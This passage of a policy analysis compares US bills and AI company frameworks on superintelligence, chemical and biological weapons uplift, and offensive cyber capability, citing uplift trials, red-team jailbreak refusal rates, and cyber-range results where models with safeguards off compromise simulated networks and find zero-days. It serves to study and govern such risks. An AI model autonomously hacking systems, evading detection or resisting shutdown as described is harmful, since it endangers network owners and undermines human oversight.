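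A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban anyone from building superintelligence, which it defines by capability. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, says a system qualifies if it matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. A system also qualifies if it is able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules in place.

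Because the two definitions are joined by "or", a system that equalled people at many tasks would be illegal even if it posed no threat to anyone, and some models on sale in 2026 arguably already qualify. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill also defines superintelligence, but a system must combine long autonomous operation, human-level ability across most domains, and a potential to modify itself in ways that could escape human control. That bill attaches only study and policy planning to the term, while the Sanders–Casar bill attaches a permanent ban to its looser definition.

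Crowell & Moring, a law firm, describes the Sanders–Casar definition differently, saying it includes the ability to accelerate AI research, get into secured systems without authorisation, and keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down. Testers could at least try to measure those abilities, but it is much harder to say when a machine has matched human cognition in general.

### A model that explains published science

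A hypothetical model explains published science better than any textbook. It has discovered nothing, and every fact it gives is in print somewhere. But it can answer questions in any order, find the step a student has misunderstood, and combine results from papers that few people have read together. Nearly all its users want to learn science, but a few want to make a weapon. The model is also large and expensive enough to meet every compute and revenue threshold, so whether an order or bill covers it depends only on the wording about danger.

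| Text | When the model's help with a weapon counts |
|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | It substantially lowers the barrier for non-experts |
| SB 1047, June 2024 | The harm would be significantly more difficult without a covered model that lacks an exemption |
| Romney bill | It raises risk above what a person could do without a covered model |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | It adds to the risk that an adversary will weaponise the system; no baseline |
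| FRONTIER Act | It is "not publicly available" and could materially contribute to a catastrophe |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No rule for weapons; only covered incidents count |
| Sanders–Casar summary | No rule for weapons; general ability is enough |

The 2023 order would probably have covered a model that helps non-experts use public information to develop a weapon. Its test was whether non-experts would find a weapon easier to design, make, acquire or use, even if the information was already public. The order's terms "substantially" and "barrier" are unclear, and "barrier" could mean time, money, skill or the chance of success. Suppose the model cuts a novice's reading from two years to six months, but the novice still fails in the laboratory every time. The model has greatly lowered the barrier to design but not the barrier to production. The order's "or" suggests that lowering one barrier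 was enough, but the model also had to pose a serious risk to security, and help that never leads to a weapon may not do that.

The Romney bill is stricter as worded. Its test is whether risk is "increased compared to baseline", without a qualifier such as "substantially" to exclude small increases. A model that helped a would-be attacker slightly would meet the test, and its developer would have to rely on safeguards to get permission to release it.

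SB 1047 counted a model as hazardous only if it made certain harms significantly easier to cause. The original bill compared this with having no covered model at all, but the June amendments assumed that people already had access to exempt covered models. A model that explained science would therefore no longer count as hazardous if an exempt rival explained it just as well. This seems fair to the developer, but it lets the baseline rise gradually. If each of ten successive models made a harm 10% easier than the last exempt one did, each increase might be too small to count as significant, yet together they would make the harm 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times easier. The bill's required safety margin might have prevented this, but the bill didn't specify its size.

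The FRONTIER Act uses "materially contribute" to describe causation but does not define it. Lawyers usually take a material contribution to be more than a trivial one, though not necessarily the main cause or one without which the harm would not have happened. Suppose a model saves a month for trained chemists who would have succeeded anyway. This would hardly count under SB 1047, since the attack would not have been significantly more difficult without the model, but the saved month could be a material contribution under the FRONTIER Act. The bill also refers to a "foreseeable and material risk", where "material" concerns likelihood. It gives no way to decide whether a one-in-10,000 chance of 10,000 deaths, which amounts to one expected death, is material.

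The phrase "not publicly available" is the hardest to apply to the imaginary model. Its developer could point out that all its facts are public and invoke an exclusion in the FRONTIER Act, under which information does not create a catastrophic risk if it is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose AI model of any size. But the weapons clause refers to "assistance", and a library does not patiently correct each reader's mistakes. A worked plan drawn from forty papers is also not obviously similar in form to the papers. The exclusion is probably better read as protecting a model that repeats a textbook but not one that acts as a tutor. Otherwise a developer could defend almost any help by tracing each sentence to a publication. Still, the developer's argument is plausible, and the bill should settle the point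 rather than leave it to a court.

The exclusion for information counts only information from public sources other than foundation models, so a developer cannot excuse a model's answer by showing that a rival model gives it too. The weapons clause has no such limit, so a developer could argue that assistance every chatbot offers is "publicly available". The exclusion also has a gap, because a website where someone has posted a model's answers is arguably a public source other than a foundation model. A drafter could close both gaps by defining the baseline as what people can do with public sources that no AI model produced.

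Even if the model posed a catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act would not necessarily keep it off the market. The licensed verifier would judge whether the model's safeguards were adequate for its expected benefits to outweigh the risk, and an excellent science teacher has large benefits. The AI Kill Switch Act would not affect the model unless an incident occurred. If a user then killed ten people with a weapon, the government would still have to show that the deaths came from unintended conduct by the model, which had only explained chemistry. The Sanders–Casar ban could apply immediately, because a model that outperforms human teachers in every science arguably exceeds people across a broad range of domains.

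### Where the bills stand

None of these texts is law. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the Romney bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, as defunct. Any other bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the November elections gave Democrats at least a 259–173 majority in the House and a 56–44 majority in the Senate.

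The FRONTIER Act is the closest to getting a second version. *Congress moves at tech pace* recounts that it began as part of a 269-page discussion draft and reached the House seven weeks later. By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that Trahan is now rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. The July definition of catastrophic risk does not include this capability, and the new version would attach duties to it without using it to decide coverage.

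The AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late August, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* page, and Crowell & Moring expects Lieu to keep pressing for it. The status of the Sanders–Casar bill is less clear. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office called it forthcoming in a September 3 release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, while Crowell & Moring reports that the sponsors introduced it in both houses that month. The firm also cites news reports that Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal protections exist.

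A bipartisan Senate safety bill may matter more than any of these. Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating it in September, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). Semafor found that AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on the unpublished draft.

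## Help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

American drafters have used adverbs such as "substantially", "significantly" and "materially" to describe how much a model helps with a weapon, but these are loose measures of uplift. To make uplift a usable legal test, drafters have to decide whom the model helps, what its help is compared with, and how far toward a weapon that help takes the person. AI companies have already had to make these choices in their safety frameworks, where they promise stronger safeguards for more dangerous models.

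### Whom, compared with what, and how far

A model that explains existing knowledge well can help a biology student a great deal but an experienced virologist hardly at all. A model that proposes new designs may help the virologist far more than the student. Novices are numerous, so helping them increases the number of people who could build known weapons. Trained scientists and state programmes are few, but they can already do most of the work, and a little help might let them build something worse than existing weapons.

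A model may be useful to scientists before it is much use to novices, even though helping novices looks like the lower bar. When specialists tried to get weapons help from Claude Mythos 5.1, a model available only to vetted users, Anthropic found that people who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors, while others carried them forward. A statute that covered only help for novices would miss a model that was useful only to scientists.

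The baseline can be textbooks, the internet or the AI models already on sale. If it includes existing models, it rises with each release, as it could have under SB 1047. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) avoids this by comparing a model with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. A fixed date keeps the test consistent over time, but testers then have to find people willing to work without newer tools.

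The route to a weapon includes planning, production and use. Suppose a novice has a 10% chance of planning correctly, then a 5% chance of producing the weapon, then a 10% chance of using it successfully:

0.10 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000

A model that raises the first figure to 80% and changes nothing else brings the total to 0.004, or 1 in 250. A legal test of planning alone would rate the model very dangerous, while a test of whether novices could complete the whole route would show that 249 out of 250 still fail, although the risk has grown eightfold. If production is practically impossible for a novice, better planning does not add to the risk. Raman and colleagues accept that knowledge alone may be tolerable in that case, but they would still set the threshold early because nobody can reliably estimate the chance of success.

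### How three companies word the threshold

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the first, CB-1, if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and deploy it. A model meets the second, CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

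OpenAI's two levels are High and Critical. In general, a High model could amplify existing pathways to severe harm and a Critical one could open unprecedented new pathways, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). OpenAI's 2025 framework also defines both levels for biology and chemistry. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses the term "critical capability level" and describes the CBRN level by the harm the model's help would add.

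| Threshold | Who gets help | Compared with what | How far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Not stated | Making or obtaining a weapon, and deploying it |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Recruiting a world-leading specialist | Designing and deploying a novel weapon |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with some relevant training | Tools available in 2021 | Creating a known threat |
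| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model can do the work through laboratory equipment | Not stated | Developing a highly dangerous novel threat, or completing the technical work unaided |
| Google DeepMind, critical level | Actors with low to medium resources | Not stated | Additional expected harm on a severe scale |
| Raman and colleagues | Any malicious user | Internet archives, scientific literature and manuals | Information, planning and execution |

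Google DeepMind's wording is the closest to a risk threshold, because expected harm depends on the model, how many people would attempt an attack and how many would be harmed. This makes it closer to what the public cares about, but outsiders can hardly check it without knowing which attack scenarios the company has in mind. In July 2026, Helen King, the company's vice president of responsibility, said the company had not reached the critical level, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026). By then, Anthropic was treating its leading models as past CB-1. Both companies could be right even if their models were equally capable, because they were applying different tests.

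None of these wordings includes a number. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, objects that the High threshold leaves unclear whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. If 1,000 novices made a serious attempt, the expected number of successes would be 0.1 under the first reading and 1,000 under the second.

### Past one threshold and short of the next

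Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026, as having CB-1 capabilities but concludes that the model does not reach CB-2. The model had trouble generating original ideas, sometimes misrepresented research because it relied on papers' abstracts, and made scientific mistakes that users without expertise failed to notice. A known weapon doesn't require original ideas, so the first weakness matters much more for CB-2 than for CB-1. The unnoticed mistakes are arguably evidence against CB-1 capabilities too, since that threshold is about people who lack expertise.

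Anthropic applies the CB-1 safeguards to Opus 5.5 as a precaution. It has not established that the model crosses the CB-1 threshold, and it admits that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether any model does. A company can restrict its own product on a suspicion, but a regulator usually has to prove the facts before it can fine anyone. A statute that used the CB-1 wording would therefore probably need to presume that a model with certain test results is past the threshold unless the developer shows otherwise.

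A model that falls between two thresholds can also be very dangerous. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5, a predecessor of Mythos 5.1, also fell short of CB-2. But according to its system card, *Claude Fable 5*, this was a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic had reworded CB-2 a few weeks earlier. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the threshold had previously referred to assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but Mythos 5 looks closer to assisting such a team than to replacing a world-leading specialist, so the older wording might well have covered it. Anthropic gave the model broader biology safeguards anyway.

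### Questions, expert ratings and written plans

The easiest way to gather evidence of a model's weapons capability is to ask it questions. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which includes questions about images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. A score like this shows that the model knows a lot of virology, but not that a person using it could do anything in a laboratory. Anthropic plans to drop another automated test because it increasingly doubts that designs with good scores would work biologically.

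In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and then rate what they got. Anthropic's uplift scale runs from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). Biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median score of 2, which means it saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, roughly a 3, while another chemist gave it a 0. No expert gave it a 4. If a law set its threshold at 3, whether it covered a model could depend on which chemist the developer hired.

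The results of another exercise are harder to reconcile with the finding on CB-2. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with someone skilled in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the five teams had a specialist in plant disease. Graders could not reliably tell which teams had a specialist, and the best team without one outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. So the model largely made up for missing expertise. But the specialists were not world-leading, the task was on paper, and there were only five teams.

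*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, notes that the CB-2 finding depends heavily on human-run evaluations like these. Mythos 5.1 had beaten several of Anthropic's benchmarks for notable capability in the automated tests, so the judgement that it fell short rested largely on the experts' opinions of its ideas, which a court would find difficult to review.

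Controlled trials give firmer evidence, because they compare people who have the model with similar people who do not. In 2025 Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another also had Claude without its safeguards. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports that, after this trial and other tests, the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave the level of uplift that called for stronger safeguards, so it applied them. With groups this small, one unusually able participant can shift the result considerably. The trial also tested only planning, and someone with a good plan would still have to do all the laboratory work. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) found no such trial at six other AI companies.

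### A trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on laboratory work is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026). In the summer of 2025, they recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. All of them could use the internet, and one group of 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Both groups first took a four-hour course in using such models.

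Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Staff set the goals but gave no instructions, and participants could try each task as often as they liked. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

Hong and colleagues' preregistered main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

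Other results favoured the AI group. On the task of growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that just misses the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the model is right, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. Because they chose this analysis after the trial ended, it deserves less weight than the one they had planned.

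The models' knowledge did not transfer well to beginners. For DNA assembly, the models often recommended the wrong materials, and a novice could not easily tell. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because much laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching than by reading.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Participants had a laboratory and materials from the start, which made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker. But they had no specialised biology software. The models also date from mid-2025, well over a year before Claude Opus 5.5, so the null result is weak evidence about newer models.

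### What a trial can prove

The trial was also too small. Hong and colleagues designed it expecting success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they estimate they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

A larger trial could settle the question, at a price. Suppose that a law covers any model that doubles novices' success, and that the rate without AI is again 6.6%. The trial then has to distinguish 6.6% from 13.2%. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, in a two-sided test, and an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling, each group needs about:

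(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) ÷ (0.132 − 0.066)² ≈ 320 people

The first bracket reflects the two error rates, the second measures how much results vary by chance, and the divisor is the square of the difference to detect. The two groups would total 640 people, over four times as many as took part. At 156 hours each, they would spend about 100,000 hours in the laboratory. If only 1% of novices succeed at a task unaided, detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 2,300 people per group. The tasks closest to building a weapon probably have the lowest success rates, so they would need the largest trials.

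Few papers propose numerical thresholds for uplift. Raman and colleagues offer numerical templates for some other dangers, with "x%" and "y%" for regulators to fill in. For CBRN weapons, their threshold is that a model is "substantially more useful" than baseline sources, which they suggest judging by expert ratings or a test of statistical significance. Statistical significance would be a bad trigger on its own because it depends on the size of the trial as well as the size of the effect. A developer could therefore stay outside the law by testing fewer people.

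The outcome depends as much on who bears the burden of proof as on the threshold. The pooled interval, 0.74 to 2.62, contains 2, so with a threshold of 2 a regulator who had to show that the models doubled success would lose, as would a developer who had to show that they did not. With a threshold of 3, the developer would win, at least if the court accepted a post hoc analysis. A law could exempt a model from the duty only if the whole interval lay below the threshold. Small trials produce wide intervals, so this rule would give developers a reason to run large ones.

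Laboratory trials are a poor way to decide which models a law covers because they take months. Hong and colleagues published half a year after their last session, by which time newer models were on sale. Question-based tests and expert ratings are faster, so a law could use them to presume that a model needs safeguards, and a developer could pay for a trial to rebut that presumption. Meanwhile, some harmless models would have safeguards they did not need.

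### Radiological and nuclear help

American bills tend to name all four kinds of CBRN weapon, but companies mostly set thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI tracked all four in its first framework but only biological and chemical capabilities in the 2025 version. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote with legal requirements in mind, lists all four. Anthropic sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but not for radiological or nuclear ones, although it discussed those risks separately when it released Claude Opus 4.6.

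Knowledge is a smaller part of the problem for nuclear and radiological weapons than for chemical and biological ones. A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which a chatbot can't supply. Producing it takes an industrial plant, and governments guard it closely. A lone novice's chance of success is so close to zero that doubling it means very little. The main concern is a state, or a group that already has the material. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for CBRN help to moderately resourced state programmes, according to Anthropic (2026). That kind of threshold suits nuclear weapons better than one based on help to novices. A radiological weapon, which spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, requires less expertise, so a model has less to add. Access to the material is again the main obstacle.

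Secrecy makes it unusually hard to test whether a model can help with nuclear weapons. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 treats information about nuclear weapon design as classified from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. Company staff without clearance therefore cannot write an answer key, and an official who confirmed that a model's answer was correct could reveal classified information. The government has to do much of the testing itself and can publish little about it.

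Under the FRONTIER Act, help with a weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available". A developer can at least search the published literature on biology, but it may be unable to tell whether an answer about nuclear design is right, let alone whether it is secret. An agency whose staff have security clearances is better placed to judge. This supports the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's choice of the Energy Department, which owns the American nuclear weapons laboratories. The drawback is that a developer learns where the threshold lies only when officials tell it that a model has crossed it.

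### Biological design tools

Biological design tools are specialised biology models, such as AlphaFold, that predict the properties of molecules or propose new ones. Scientists use them to develop medicines and vaccines. Most cannot hold a conversation and would be of little use to a novice, so they would appear harmless in a test of novice uplift.

A tool that made one difficult design step much easier for an expert would not meet CB-1, because it would not help beginners. It would probably not meet CB-2 either, because it would help with only one step. It might meet OpenAI's Critical level if that step were the only thing preventing an expert from creating a novel threat. The FRONTIER Act would not cover it, because such tools fall far below the Act's compute threshold.

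The distinction between these tools and general models is also becoming less clear. Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to predict which altered versions of a harmless virus's outer shell would assemble correctly, and by reasoning alone it did better than a simple application of ESM-2, a protein model. The gap left by the word "primarily" in the 2023 order is therefore a practical problem.

The greatest difficulty is that a chatbot and a design tool may be dangerous only together. The chatbot can explain how to run the tool and interpret its output, and the tool can supply designs that the chatbot could not produce. A trial could detect this by using four groups on a harmless stand-in task, here with invented results:

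| | Without the design tool | With the design tool |
|---|---|---|
| Without the chatbot | 4% succeed | 5% succeed |
| With the chatbot | 6% succeed | 20% succeed |

The tool alone adds one percentage point to the success rate and the chatbot alone adds two, but together they add sixteen. A law that covered only models that at least doubled the success rate when tested alone would cover neither, although the combination raises the rate fivefold.

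A drafter could define capability as what people can do with the model and any other publicly available tools. That would cover the combination of the model and those tools, but it would also make a chatbot's legal status depend on what others release. If a university published a powerful design tool, the law could start to apply to a chatbot that had not changed.

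## Offensive cyber operations

Testers can measure a model's hacking ability more directly than its ability to help with biological weapons. The model can attempt a whole attack on a practice network while testers watch, so they do not have to recruit novices or equip a laboratory. But deciding which results should worry a legislature is harder, because defenders need almost every ability that attackers use.

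### Abilities that attackers and defenders share

"Offensive cyber operations" covers several abilities. One is finding vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone use a system in ways its owner did not intend. A vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about is called a zero-day. Another ability is writing exploits, which are programs that use a vulnerability to gain access or control. A serious intrusion usually takes many more steps, as the intruder moves from machine to machine and tries to avoid detection. A model can help a person with any of these steps or carry out the whole operation alone.

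| Ability | What an attacker gets | What a defender gets |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | A way in | A chance to repair the flaw |
| Writing exploits | Access or control | Proof that a flaw is real, and a way to rank repairs |
| Running a many-step intrusion | Valuable data or machines | A rehearsal, with the owner's permission, of how far an intruder would get |
| Avoiding detection | More time inside | A check on whether the alarms work |
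| Working without a human | More attacks with fewer people | Regular checks on more systems than staff could cover |

*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, says that defenders most need to make full use of AI for finding, ranking and fixing security flaws. Every organisation with a network needs someone to look for such flaws, whereas only a few researchers in biology have a similar need for dangerous knowledge.

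Criminal law distinguishes security testing from criminal hacking by whether the network's owner consented. A company that hires a tester to break into its network has permitted what would otherwise be a crime. A model has the same ability in both cases, so a legal definition based only on ability cannot distinguish between the two uses.

Some abilities favour one side. Finding new flaws helps defenders a good deal if the software's maker learns of them first and can repair the code. Writing exploits for flaws that are already public probably helps attackers more, because many organisations are slow to install patches. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to install them within hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Avoiding detection also favours attackers, because fewer defenders need to do it. A legislature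 could define the category by the ability to avoid detection, but the definition would miss a model that lacks this ability and could still break into most unmonitored networks.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework defines cyber offence by its effects, such as significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors. In principle, this definition excludes help to defenders. However, it again raises the question of uplift, or how much a model would help a human attacker. The main government tests of hacking give little evidence of this because they measure what a model does alone.

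A law can also deal with the overlap through the duties it imposes. When OpenAI announced safeguards for its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, it limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It planned to widen access for defenders later and give everyone else a more restricted version. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards will sometimes stop legitimate security work. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden cyber help, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on further filters to catch the requests that Astra does not refuse.

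### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI has described its High level in two ways. Its 2025 framework refers to a model that removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating attacks on reasonably hardened targets (systems set up to resist attack). In December 2025, OpenAI referred instead to models that can write working remote exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or give real help with complex, hard-to-detect intrusions into companies or industrial sites. A model that cheaply repeated familiar attacks thousands of times might meet only the first description.

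A model reaches the Critical level if it can do either of these things:

- find zero-days "of all severity levels" and develop working exploits for them in many hardened, real-world critical systems, without human intervention;
- devise and carry out new strategies for a complete attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. It designated Astra as Critical on September 1, about seven months after releasing the first High model. Under the Romney bill, officials might have reviewed the definition of a covered model only once every two years.

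OpenAI promises not to deploy a model it rates High until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, and a model it rates Critical needs such safeguards during development as well. Requiring them that early makes sense for hacking, because a model can attack real systems while its developer is still testing it. A statute that applied only on release would come too late to prevent such attacks.

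The wording of the Critical threshold would be difficult to enforce as law. OpenAI's evidence included Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that this test gives the model a known vulnerability and asks for a complete exploit. The score therefore doesn't measure the ability to find flaws. OpenAI also worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra found and used two zero-days while taking that test. In expert-led tests, it also discovered unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

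This is strong evidence of skill, but a defendant could argue that two products are not "many" and that a browser is not a critical system. OpenAI could treat the threshold as met despite those doubts, as Anthropic did with CB-1, but a statute would have to specify how many systems are enough and which ones are critical.

### Short exercises and time horizons

The oldest and cheapest test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must exploit a planted weakness to find hidden text. Scores rose quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's model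 succeeded on 73% of expert-level exercises, which no model had completed before April 2025.

These exercises test one skill at a time and soon become saturated, meaning that the best models score too high for the test to tell them apart. For example, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on short network attack tasks and 85% on short tasks in finding and exploiting flaws. Astra scored 100% on both kinds of task.

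Irregular's harder test, FrontierCyber, uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges, against 34 for Sol. Irregular had sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty, and the predictions were not very good:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

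Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. A statute that covered any model able to solve "hard" tasks would depend on labels that do not reliably match how difficult the tasks are for models.

Human working time is a more natural scale. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a success rate of 80% and allows each model 2.5 million tokens per task. On that basis, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

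In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Starting from 16 minutes, the two rates give these horizons after one year:

16 minutes × 2^(12/8) ≈ 45 minutes

16 minutes × 2^(12/4.7) ≈ 94 minutes

Even at the faster rate, going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take about 23 months. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced about six months after releasing Sonnet 4.5, succeeded on every attempt at all six of AISI's tasks that take experts eight hours or more. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six. Both models were well ahead of the 4.7-month trend, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a new trend or a single jump.

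AISI also could not say how long the models' time horizons were. The longest task in the set takes 12 hours, and few human experts have attempted the longest ones. AISI timed people on just over a third of all its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It limits tokens to hold scores down, because without the limit the models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. If a law had set its threshold at a horizon of 24 hours, nobody could have said in May 2026 whether Mythos Preview had crossed it.

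### Simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated network on which a model has to carry out a whole intrusion. AISI's first well-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company. Completing it requires 32 steps, which would take a human professional about 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. In April 2026, Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version finished in 6 of 10.

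Ten attempts are too few to show that the later version was better at this range. By Fisher's exact test, a gap that large would occur about 37% of the time if the two versions were equally good. But the later version also finished Cooling Tower, a second range that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concludes that a developer can noticeably change a model's abilities without releasing a new model. A law therefore has to specify whether a finding about one version applies to the next.

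Both ranges were much easier to attack than a well-run company. The model started with access to the network. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* notes that the ranges also had no active defenders or security monitoring. So AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no planted route for an attacker.

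On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models with their safeguards off had solved this previously unsolved cybersecurity simulation in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra finished all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra all 11. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply a true success rate of at least 74%, at 95% confidence, so luck cannot explain the result.

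GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168. At that price, an attacker could try to break into 100 such networks for about $17,000. Many small intrusions could together do a great deal of damage, but the FRONTIER Act's single-incident condition might exclude that damage.

Zero Energy also lacked much of what a real intruder would face. It ran automated protection on its machines but had no security staff, human or AI, to notice an attack and respond. Some standard Windows protections were off because they did not work well in the simulation. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without login details, so they never had to break in from outside.

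The lack of defenders matters more than the other simplifications because Irregular found little improvement in evading detection. On short evasion tasks, Sol averaged 51% and the newer Astra 52%, although Astra had improved at most of the things defenders also do. No AISI range has yet seriously tested evasion. Irregular's set has only 22 short tasks in total, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that success on an unmonitored network may be a poor predictor of success on a monitored one.

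Many real networks are not closely monitored, though. The NCSC's Peter Haigh warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

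Outside testers have reached different conclusions about how Astra performs against hardened targets. AISI's researchers said Zero Energy supported the Critical rating for both Astra models, according to Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). Irregular found that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Both findings can be true if a network can be hardened without being fully hardened, but OpenAI's definition does not specify how much hardening it requires. AISI's result fits the second Critical condition fairly well, since the models received one objective and devised their own way to reach it.

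### Three possible legal lines

A legislature could set the threshold for dangerous cyber abilities at a fixed score on a short exercise, completion of a named cyber range, or an advantage over freely available tools. The table applies all three tests to the same models, with one column for each of two ranges. No published short exercise covers every model, so the first column uses whichever results are available, which a statute could not do. The last column assumes that free models catch up after six months.

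| Model | At least 50% on short exercises | Finishes The Last Ones | Finishes Zero Energy | Ahead of free tools in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | No | No | Not tested | No |
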